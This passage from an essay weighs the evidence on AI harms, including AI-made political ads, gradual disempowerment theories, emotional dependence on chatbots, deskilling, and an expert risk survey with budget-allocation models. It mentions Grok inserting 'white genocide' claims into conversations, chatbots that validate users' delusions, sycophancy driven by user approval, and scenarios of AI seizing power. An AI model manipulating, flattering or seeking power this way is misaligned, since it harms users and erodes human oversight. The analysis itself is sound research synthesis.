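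Spending on AI-generated political ads rose quickly as election day approached. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, reported $80 million in spending on almost 170 ads, many of which did not disclose their use of AI because state disclosure laws vary. Ten days later, the total had reached at least $137 million and 220 ads, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

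These sums are a poor measure of deception because they show what campaigns paid to air the ads, whether AI made only a background or fabricated a speech. Rogelberg describes examples of both, including substitutes for stock footage and an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The $187 million spent on AI-made ads was also less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion in midterm spending that AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, had forecast.

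The spending figures also do not show whether the ads changed any votes, and earlier research gives some reason to doubt that they did. Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran 59 experiments on American political ads and found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. AI might let a campaign make more ads for the same money, but viewers can still ignore them.

### Whether the harm is still underrated

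People who think the danger is underrated can accept most of this evidence and still point to harms it does not cover, such as those from coordinated fake accounts. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages, while AI agents can each keep up a personality, take part in a local group for months and reply to other members. They may not need to win arguments, since people are often influenced by what everybody else seems to think. The little-noticed Iranian comments are evidence that simple versions of this tactic don't work, but weaker evidence against patient versions, which are also harder to detect.

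Chatbots may also become a main source of news. In 2025, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 7% of people in its international survey used them for news each week, including 15% of those under 25. A company that controls a popular chatbot already has an audience, which the Russian and Iranian operators lacked. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place. A biased choice of sources would be harder to notice, and the experiment with the altered assistant did not test this.

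Fakes can also do harm by casting doubt on real evidence. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-made. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation gained support, but the tactic did not work when there was video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so video may now be easier to dismiss. Counting viral fakes would not capture this harm, because the evidence being dismissed is real.

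The opposing case is that AI makes political material easier to produce, but production was already easy and was never the main constraint on persuasion. Long before AI, people had more political material than they could read, and most of them avoid much of it. They also judge claims partly by who makes them, and a new account or an unknown website has little credibility. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news, takes this position on elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he considers AI unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future, but worries that it will harm democracy by steadily eroding trust in institutions.

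The evidence so far supports the view that reach and trust limit AI's influence on votes and policy opinions. The one large test in ordinary use found a small effect, and the known campaigns gained most of their audience by older methods. There is less evidence about slanted chatbots and about people doubting genuine recordings, so it is too early to conclude that these are harmless.

Several findings would strengthen the case that the harm is underrated. Researchers might repeat the eight-week experiment during a major election and find that votes shifted by several points. Investigators might uncover a network of AI accounts that built a large following without help from established outlets or paid promotion. Auditors who asked a chatbot the same political questions every week might find that its answers had moved in one direction, and surveys might show its users moving the same way. The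 case would also be stronger if conversations about voting rose from one in 200 to one in 20, or if juries and voters often rejected genuine recordings.

The view that reach and trust limit how much AI changes minds would be stronger if further trials in ordinary use, especially with chatbots trained to persuade, also found effects close to zero. It would also be stronger if campaigns that produced far more AI content than before attracted no larger audience. The 2028 US presidential election will be a harder test than the midterms if researchers recruit voters and record their views before the campaign begins.

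## How slow social harms build up and why they are hard to measure

Slow social harm consists of many small changes in how people work, whom they confide in and what they believe. Researchers therefore have no single date, such as an election, on which to look for an effect of AI. Two theories describe how such changes could end in catastrophe. The evidence on harms that researchers can already study is much more modest, and mostly covers short periods or small effects.

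### How small disruptions could add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. A decisive catastrophe is a single, sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources for its own goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse.

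Her argument for accumulative risk starts with local damage. For example, AI-generated fakes might pollute one country's news while automation puts one group of workers out of work. The damage spreads because the economy, politics and the armed forces depend on one another. Different kinds of damage also make each other worse, since people who distrust their government are less likely to accept its plan for the unemployed. Eventually society loses much of its ability to repair itself, and a further shock causes a collapse.

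Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation has ruined public debate, surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with their own crises cannot cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Defending power grids and preserving public trust would both help prevent this catastrophe.

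One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies also recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread quickly than that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring and simulation tools. Without those tools, it will be hard to tell how close any society is to a tipping point.

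Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains why regulators might not act in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Individual failures therefore did not lead to stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. Similarly, a regulator who assesses AI products one at a time may see a large benefit and a tiny risk in each, and would see a reason for caution only by considering them together.

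She was responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI. They reply that the model can include accumulative risks because it covers very long periods. They add that a slow process can end suddenly, since AI systems might gather power gradually and only then destroy humanity.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence that needs no final shock. Their argument has six main claims:

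1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people do.
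5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich from AI can use its money to change laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument on the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. A government that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to, and they expect tax revenue from AI companies to have a similar effect. Wages have long made up about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies have to make things that ordinary people want. If wages disappeared, that pressure would weaken. Harmful ideologies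 have also been limited by their need for living followers to spread them, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that ruined its followers.

Slow social harms can build up without any AI system seeking power. A manager who replaces a team with cheaper software, or a minister who automates a benefits office, may be making a sensible decision. Competition then puts pressure on those who hold back.

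*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, makes a detailed objection. It argues that some people will still own companies and other assets after wages disappear, and that governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The few people who lead powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and agree among themselves to prevent it. The post therefore considers it more likely that a small elite will keep its power while everyone else loses theirs. Its rough guess is that a future in which all humans lose power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

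Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If citizens live on state payments, they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Owners who start out rich may also lose power, as England's landed aristocracy did to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The objection is fairly strong against the claim that everyone would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for people outside the elite, because the author accepts that states would have less reason to look after them.

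The author also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That would work for harms that remain visible and reversible. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that the problem itself would weaken the means societies use to correct mistakes, such as elections, strikes and protests.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both theories describe feedback that makes the damage worse but none that slows it down, and show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of rising risk allows for local recoveries, but her scenario does not explain who would bring them about. Opposition would not necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička expects that conflict over the mere prospect of very advanced AI could cause some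 of the worst disruption.

Present evidence can test only the early steps of these theories. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Nobody can observe the second condition in advance, but researchers can check whether people are starting to rely on AI in ways that weaken their relationships, skills or grasp of facts.

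### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In the largest well-known trial of emotional dependence, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over 28 days. Researchers working with OpenAI randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how those preferences changed.

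| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot make people more willing to have more of them. It is weaker evidence of harm, because people may not act on a stated preference, and someone who has found a useful source of advice might reasonably want to use it again. The trial's original report also found that people who discussed personal matters tended to become less emotionally dependent than those who had open-ended conversations.

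Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is worse than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, for three weeks with people who played word games instead. The researchers found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But the study had fewer than 200 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect, and three weeks is a short time for relationships to change.

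The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters and companions. It surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who kept doing so had slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link between chatbot use and well-being.

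The researchers measured that time in the same survey as later chatbot use and well-being, so they could not tell which changed first. Losing touch with friends may lead a person to turn to a chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original users did not return for the second survey, and those who did may not be typical. Heavy attachment is not inevitable, since 108 of the 439 who returned had stopped using Character.AI.

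Some people benefit from using chatbots. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots designed for clinical use reduce depression and distress, at least in the short term. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which emotional attachment to a chatbot was associated with greater well-being but a less clear sense of self. An average across all users could hide a large benefit for one group and serious harm to another.

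Company data give a better idea of how common the worrying conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, for example by agreeing that strangers were persecuting them. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

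These figures measure warning signs rather than harm, and the companies that produced them have an interest in the result. But Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, also found that users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This is awkward for developers, because a company that trains its models to win approval could make the problem worse without meaning to.

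Families have described the most serious harm in lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of intimate conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families made similar claims. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Cases like these are a strong reason to investigate a product, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs or how many deaths a supportive chatbot has prevented.

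### Loss of skill and judgement

The evidence on skill is somewhat stronger, because researchers can take the AI away and see how people perform. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

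Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. Both experiments are good evidence that AI can stop people learning a new skill, though neither shows that people lose skills they already have.

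In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors carried out without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors also had the tool for many other procedures, where it may have helped them find more growths. The lower detection rate without AI matters most when the tool fails or is unavailable.

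Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They consider a lost skill disempowering only if people need it to understand the world accurately or act on their own values. A programmer who forgets some syntax probably loses little, but a judge who can no longer assess evidence without an AI summary cannot tell when the summary is wrong.

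Tests before release are poorly suited to measuring slow social harms. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a chatbot gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A developer might correctly find that no single answer could do much damage, but a year later some users may be following every answer without checking it.

### Shared facts and jobs

Persuasion experiments measure whether AI can change someone's opinion, but people can also lose trust in true information without adopting a false belief. In a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Filipe Campante and colleagues showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. The readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations.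 But they visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often afterward, and slightly more of them were still subscribers five months later.

This suggests that AI fakes can lower people's trust in news overall while making them value a reliable source more. But newspaper subscribers are unusually committed to the news, and people who already distrust every source might stop following it. Long-running surveys do not show how much of the decline in trust is due to AI. Gallup found that 28% of Americans trusted the mass media in 2025, a record low, but the figure had already fallen to 34% by 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used.

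Job losses are easier to count but just as hard to attribute to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied American payroll records and reported in August 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They adjusted for shocks that affected a whole company but could not fully exclude those that mainly affected its junior staff, such as a correction after technology companies overhired during the pandemic. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or stop hiring beginners without giving a reason.

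### Why the evidence stays thin

After a cyberattack, investigators can examine the victim's computers. They have no similar place to start with slow harm, because it has no single responsible agent or defining event, a point Chin makes about gradual loss of control. A person who sees friends slightly less each year may never report a problem, and nobody else will record one.

Comparison groups are also disappearing. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The others may differ in other ways, such as having stricter parents or more friends. Even someone who never uses AI may have classmates, teachers and employers who do. A trial that takes chatbots away from a few people for a month cannot recreate a society in which nobody has them.

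Phones and social media make it even harder to isolate AI's effect. Young Americans were spending less time together in person long before chatbots became popular, and researchers still disagree about how much of that decline phones caused. A person may now use a phone to watch short videos, read AI-written posts and talk to an AI companion. If that person becomes lonelier, researchers who ask only about chatbots may attribute the loneliness to the wrong product.

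People also disagree about what counts as harm. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that some existing questionnaires, especially those based on time spent, did not match young adults' own views of their dependence on AI. A programmer who uses a chatbot eight hours a day for work may score as dependent without feeling dependent. For some harms the disagreement is about values, since handing a decision to a competent AI system may seem like losing control to one person and good management to another.

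The difficulty of measuring social harm also affects expert surveys. In MIT's survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Two experts could therefore give a risk the same rating while one had deaths in mind and the other a loss of freedom.

### A small effect on a billion people

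Small effects matter because so many people use AI. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and, as a result, each loses on average the equivalent of about nine hours of healthy life a year, or a thousandth of a year. Together they would lose a million years of healthy life every year.

Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years. The expected annual loss is 1% of 4 million years of life, or 40,000 years. On these invented numbers, the loss from the slow harm is 25 times the expected loss from the attack.

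The result depends mainly on the average effect per user. The two harms would be equal if the average loss were only 21 minutes per user per year. If chatbots instead made each user better off by an average of nine hours a year, the million years would be a benefit. Current research cannot even establish whether the average effect is good or bad. A trial would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups, far more than any trial described here, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a hundredth of a standard deviation.

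If the attack killed 10 million people, at the same odds, the expected loss would be 4 million years and the attack would be the greater danger. Some people would reject the whole method because they do not accept that a few lost hours for each of a billion people can outweigh thousands of deaths.

### Early signs of deterioration

Researchers can check whether things are getting worse before a collapse happens. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and AI's role in courts and policymaking. The table combines some of these measures with others that follow from the studies above.

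| What to measure | What would be a warning |
|---|---|
| How well professionals do a sample of their work without AI | Scores fall for several years, even if work done with AI improves |
| How often regular users accept advice that researchers know to be wrong | The share rises the longer people have used the product |
| Time that the same people spend with others, surveyed every few months | It falls after chatbot use increases, not before |
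| How often people reject genuine recordings as fake | The share rises, including for recordings from sources they used to trust |
| Wages as a share of national income | The share drops well below its long-run level while AI's share of output grows |
| Appeals against automated decisions by public bodies | Fewer people can get a human official to change a decision |

None of these indicators would prove that AI was responsible. Wages could fall as a share of income because of trade or weaker unions, for example. If several indicators worsened together, and worsened most where people used AI most, it would be much harder to attribute the changes to other causes.

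Companies could provide better evidence by introducing features in stages. A developer adding long-term memory to its chatbot could withhold the feature from a random 5% of adult users for six months, then compare how lonely the two groups were. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very small effect would show up. Shi and colleagues want regulators to require major platforms to commission and publish independent audits of whether people who use AI heavily for emotional support have less human contact.

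Institutions could also test how vulnerable society is to AI. Vredenburgh suggests modelling such tests on the stress tests that central banks now use to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock. For example, a hospital might switch off its AI tools for a day, with extra staff on hand, and record which tasks nobody could still do properly. The first test is the most urgent, because a hospital that waits until all its staff have trained with AI will have no earlier results to compare them with.

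## Comparing attention with estimated harm

No single set of measurements covers hacking, terrorism, disinformation and slow social harm, so comparisons between them depend heavily on expert judgement. The MIT-led survey of 272 experts is the most systematic attempt to collect that judgement. Saeri and colleagues ran it in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

### How the experts rated 24 risks

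The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues collected the first ratings in September 2025 and repeated the process in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of possible raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

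In its survey, the research group MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm by 2030 if governments and organisations took no new AI-specific measures. Experts divided 100 points among the levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, an expert who gave them 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points in that order estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.15.

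The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The figures in the last column are for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
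|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to build and release AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order of these five means little, since their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points. The experts considered power centralization about as dangerous as AI-enabled weapons and hacking combined, yet only one of the US federal documents counted earlier covers power centralization in detail.

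Disinformation campaigns did not make the top five. "False information" in this survey means errors that AI systems spread by accident, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment, and between 5% and 10% for deliberate disinformation and surveillance, assuming pragmatic efforts.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts named them. Power centralization followed at 23.5%, then disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%.

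Overreliance on AI came eighth on the list of worries but only twentieth for severity. Experts may have been reacting to vivid risks outside their own fields, or they may have cared about things the severity scale doesn't measure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale's thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change, which could have lowered the scores for slow social harm.

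### What counted as a catastrophe

A catastrophe in this survey did not have to involve deaths. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level reached by any one kind of harm. A wave of hacking that killed nobody but reached the $100 billion threshold for financial loss would therefore count the same as a pandemic that killed two million people.

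That financial threshold is fairly low for a five-year period, since ten attacks as costly as NotPetya would reach it. At least one expert seems to have read it as $20 billion a year and thought that scams worldwide already cost well over that.

People also run scams without AI, and it is unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI. One expert saw no realistic way to keep the loss of a shared reality below the catastrophic level, and cited the costs of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the survey, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed. Nobody asked the experts for a second estimate without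 AI, so his question can't be answered from the survey.

The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined into one, because the same event could count under several headings and one catastrophe could make another more likely. If the catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this kind of conclusion.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these don't contradict the survey's because they are for a far worse event, the death of about 800 million people. The survey's numbers may still be too high, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do.

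The experts were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves, so they were probably more worried than AI experts in general. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. They disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, and an average would not show this. For example, if one expert in five put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and the rest put it at 6%, the average would be about 21%.

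The answers are also a year old. The experts gave them before Anthropic announced Mythos and before AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026, so they might now rate hacking higher.

MIT's list has no category for terrorism, so the survey has no separate figure for it, and the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks partly reflects fear of terrorism. The severity scale is also too coarse for most terrorist attacks. It rates an attack that kills up to 99 people as "substantial" and one that kills between 100 and a million as "severe". The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, would get the same rating as an attack that killed 900,000.

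### Why incident counts favour visible harm

Records of incidents avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on predictions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harms and near misses involving AI. According to the World Internet Conference, the monitor recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 6,900.

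The monitor's total can rise without a rise in harm. Software gathers and sorts the news reports, and the World Internet Conference's panel warns that changes in press coverage or in the monitor's methods can raise the total. An event appears only if somebody notices the harm and connects it with AI, and a journalist then reports it, which is much more likely for some harms than for others.

For example, before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video claimed that candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. People could see at once what was wrong with it, and it was an obvious news story. The platform removed the video after receiving reports, and Connolly won.

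The Bank of Korea, by contrast, found that employment among 15- to 29-year-olds in industries highly exposed to AI fell by 268,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how companies hire. The decline may have affected far more people than the video did, but no single day of it would give a reporter an AI incident to cover. A database that included both would count each as one entry.

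Incident counts also miss successful spying, which victims may never discover, and catastrophes that have not happened yet, so they are a poor guide to very slow or very rare harms. Editors at the AI Incident Database, an older project, review the reports people submit. This should catch some sorting errors, but most of the database's material still comes from the press.

The problem is different for terrorism, where counting the monitor's entries would understate the use of AI and relying on their labels would overstate the certainty of its effects. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* is a single entry, although the group's former members described extensive use by two factions. In the entry's summary, an AI system wrote that chatbots "directly improved" the group's capabilities, and the entry lists death and injury among the harms. That goes further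 than Juelich's research, which did not measure whether AI had led to more deaths.

The World Internet Conference's panel combined incident records, tests of models and expert opinion. It found that criminal misuse and false or synthetic content already cause substantial harm, while AI's long-term effects on work, education and thinking have so far caused limited harm. This is weak evidence that slow social harm is small, because the panel relied partly on the same news-based counts that tend to miss it.

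The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the evidence on each risk separately and does not rank the risks by expected harm. Bengio and colleagues found that people use AI for manipulation, though not yet widely, and that systematic data on AI-enabled crime was scarce. They saw no clear effect on overall employment, though demand for beginners had weakened in some occupations. The review is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than an incident count, but it doesn't show which risk should get additional funding. It came out in February 2026, before most of that year's evidence on hacking appeared.

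### Why effort should not simply match harm

Even a perfect ranking of the harms would not settle how to divide effort among them. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to match their effort to the expected harm. But if one risk is much easier to reduce than another, following that advice would waste some effort. Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that their survey did not ask which measures would work or how easily each risk could be reduced.

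A simple model shows how much tractability matters. Suppose that the harm averted from each risk is

harm × tractability × ln(effort)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, because each doubling of effort averts the same amount of harm. Going from 10 units of effort to 20 does as much good as going from 20 to 40.

The next unit of effort on a risk then averts harm of about harm × tractability ÷ effort, where effort is the amount already spent on that risk. If this figure is higher for terrorism than for hacking, moving a unit of effort from preventing hacking to preventing terrorism reduces total harm. The division of effort is best when the figure is equal for every risk, because no such move then helps. This happens when each risk's share of the effort is proportional to its harm multiplied by its tractability.

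The inputs in the next table are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates of the four dangers.

| Risk | Harm | Tractability | Harm × tractability | Share if effort matches harm | Best share | Best share if slow harm's tractability is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 42% | 68% | 54% |
| Terrorism | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| Disinformation | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 17% | 9% | 7% |
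| Slow social harm | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 33% | 9% | 29% |

The four products add up to 22, so cyberattack gets 15/22 of the effort, or 68%. Slow social harm does four-fifths as much damage as cyberattack but gets only 9%, because effort against it achieves so little. If its tractability rises from 0.05 to 0.2 and its harm stays the same, its product becomes 8, the total becomes 28, and its share rises to 29%. Two people who agree on how much damage chatbots do to relationships could therefore still disagree about whether the subject deserves a tenth of the effort or nearly a third.

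A funder who doesn't know which tractability estimate is right can use an average. If 0.05 and 0.2 are equally likely, the average is 0.125 and slow social harm should get 20% of the money. Research into what works could be valuable because the answer would change how the rest of the money should be spent.

The Delphi survey provides a little evidence on tractability. The experts thought pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about 43%, from 21% to 12%. For power centralization, they estimated a cut of about 39%, from 18% to 11%. In the invented example, if slow social harm were as tractable as cyberattack, its best share would be 38%.

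But the experts did not say what these efforts would cost, and they may have had different efforts in mind. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the largest risks had the most room to fall. So the similar percentages are only a weak reason to doubt the sixfold gap in tractability used in the example.

The model is useful only for comparing ways to divide a budget. Its figures can't be taken literally, because they imply that 68 units of effort would avert 63 points of harm from cyberattack, which is more than the 50 points that exist. Dividing every tractability value by ten would fix this without changing any of the shares.

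A logarithm also poorly describes work that achieves nothing below a certain size. The previous section's trial of chatbots' average effect would need more than 300,000 people, and a funder who paid for a tenth of it might learn almost nothing. In such cases, funding one large project in full can be better than giving every risk its calculated share.

### Mistakes that distort the comparison

The next unit of effort should go where it would avert the most harm, but people who complain about neglect often compare totals instead. Suppose society now devotes 80 units of effort to cyberattack, 5 to terrorism, 10 to disinformation and 5 to slow social harm. With the original inputs, the next unit would avert about 0.19 points of harm from cyberattack, 0.2 from disinformation, 0.4 from slow social harm and 0.6 from terrorism. Terrorism should therefore get that unit, even though it is the smallest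 of the four harms.

A risk's share of effort can exceed its share of harm without being too large. At the best division in the table, cyberattack gets 68% of the effort but causes only 42% of the harm. Moving effort from cyberattack to any of the other risks would increase the total harm.

Counting a harm twice also distorts the shares. Suppose that 5 of terrorism's 10 points in the example come from terrorists who hack, and that the figure for cyberattack already includes those 5 points. Removing the duplicate cuts terrorism's best share from 14% to 7%. The Delphi survey has the same problem on a larger scale. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competition among developers and countries "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so adding the harm from a race to the harm from the unsafe models it produced would count some of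 it twice.

How much AI safety funders should spend on a risk also depends on what others already spend on it. Suppose the funders have 100 units to spend, and police and intelligence agencies already spend 20 on terrorists' use of AI, as effectively as the funders would. Ideally, about 16 of the combined 120 units would go to terrorism. The agencies already spend more than that, so the funders should add nothing. But if only 5 of the agencies' 20 units go to work that the funders would otherwise have to pay for, the combined budget is 105 units, of which about 14 should go to terrorism, and the funders should add 9.

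The same reasoning applies to hacking. The research firm Gartner forecast that organisations would spend $213 billion on computer security in 2025. Much of that money pays for defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI, so AI safety spending on hacking is also a small addition to a much larger effort. Comparing only AI safety budgets could therefore overstate or understate how well people are protected against hacking relative to terrorism, depending on whether the security industry does less or more than the police.

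Burnham reports that the MIT researchers are working on an index that will compare what experts recommend with what developers, businesses and governments do. It should show which recommended measures are missing. To show where additional effort would do the most good, it would also need estimates of each measure's cost and how much harm it would prevent.

Some defences reduce several risks at once, and a comparison that assigns each defence to a single risk will undervalue them. Suppose one unit of funding for detecting suspicious accounts averts 0.2 points of harm each from hacking, terrorism and disinformation, while the same amount spent on a tool that only stops hackers averts 0.4. A funder who looked only at hacking would choose the specialised tool, although the account checks avert 0.6 points in total. Saeri and colleagues note that AI developers can often reduce many risks together,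 for example by filtering a model's output or protecting the model from theft. Those measures do less about power centralization or unemployment, which depend more on competition policy and labour law than on how a company builds its model.

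## Good and bad reasons for unequal attention

Hacking could deserve the most testing even if it is not the largest danger, because the best division of effort also depends on what testing can achieve. Defenders of the present priorities can cite the nature of hacking and the other institutions already dealing with terrorism and propaganda. Critics suspect that the real causes of these priorities are convenience, profit, training and bureaucratic habit.

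### The case for putting hacking first

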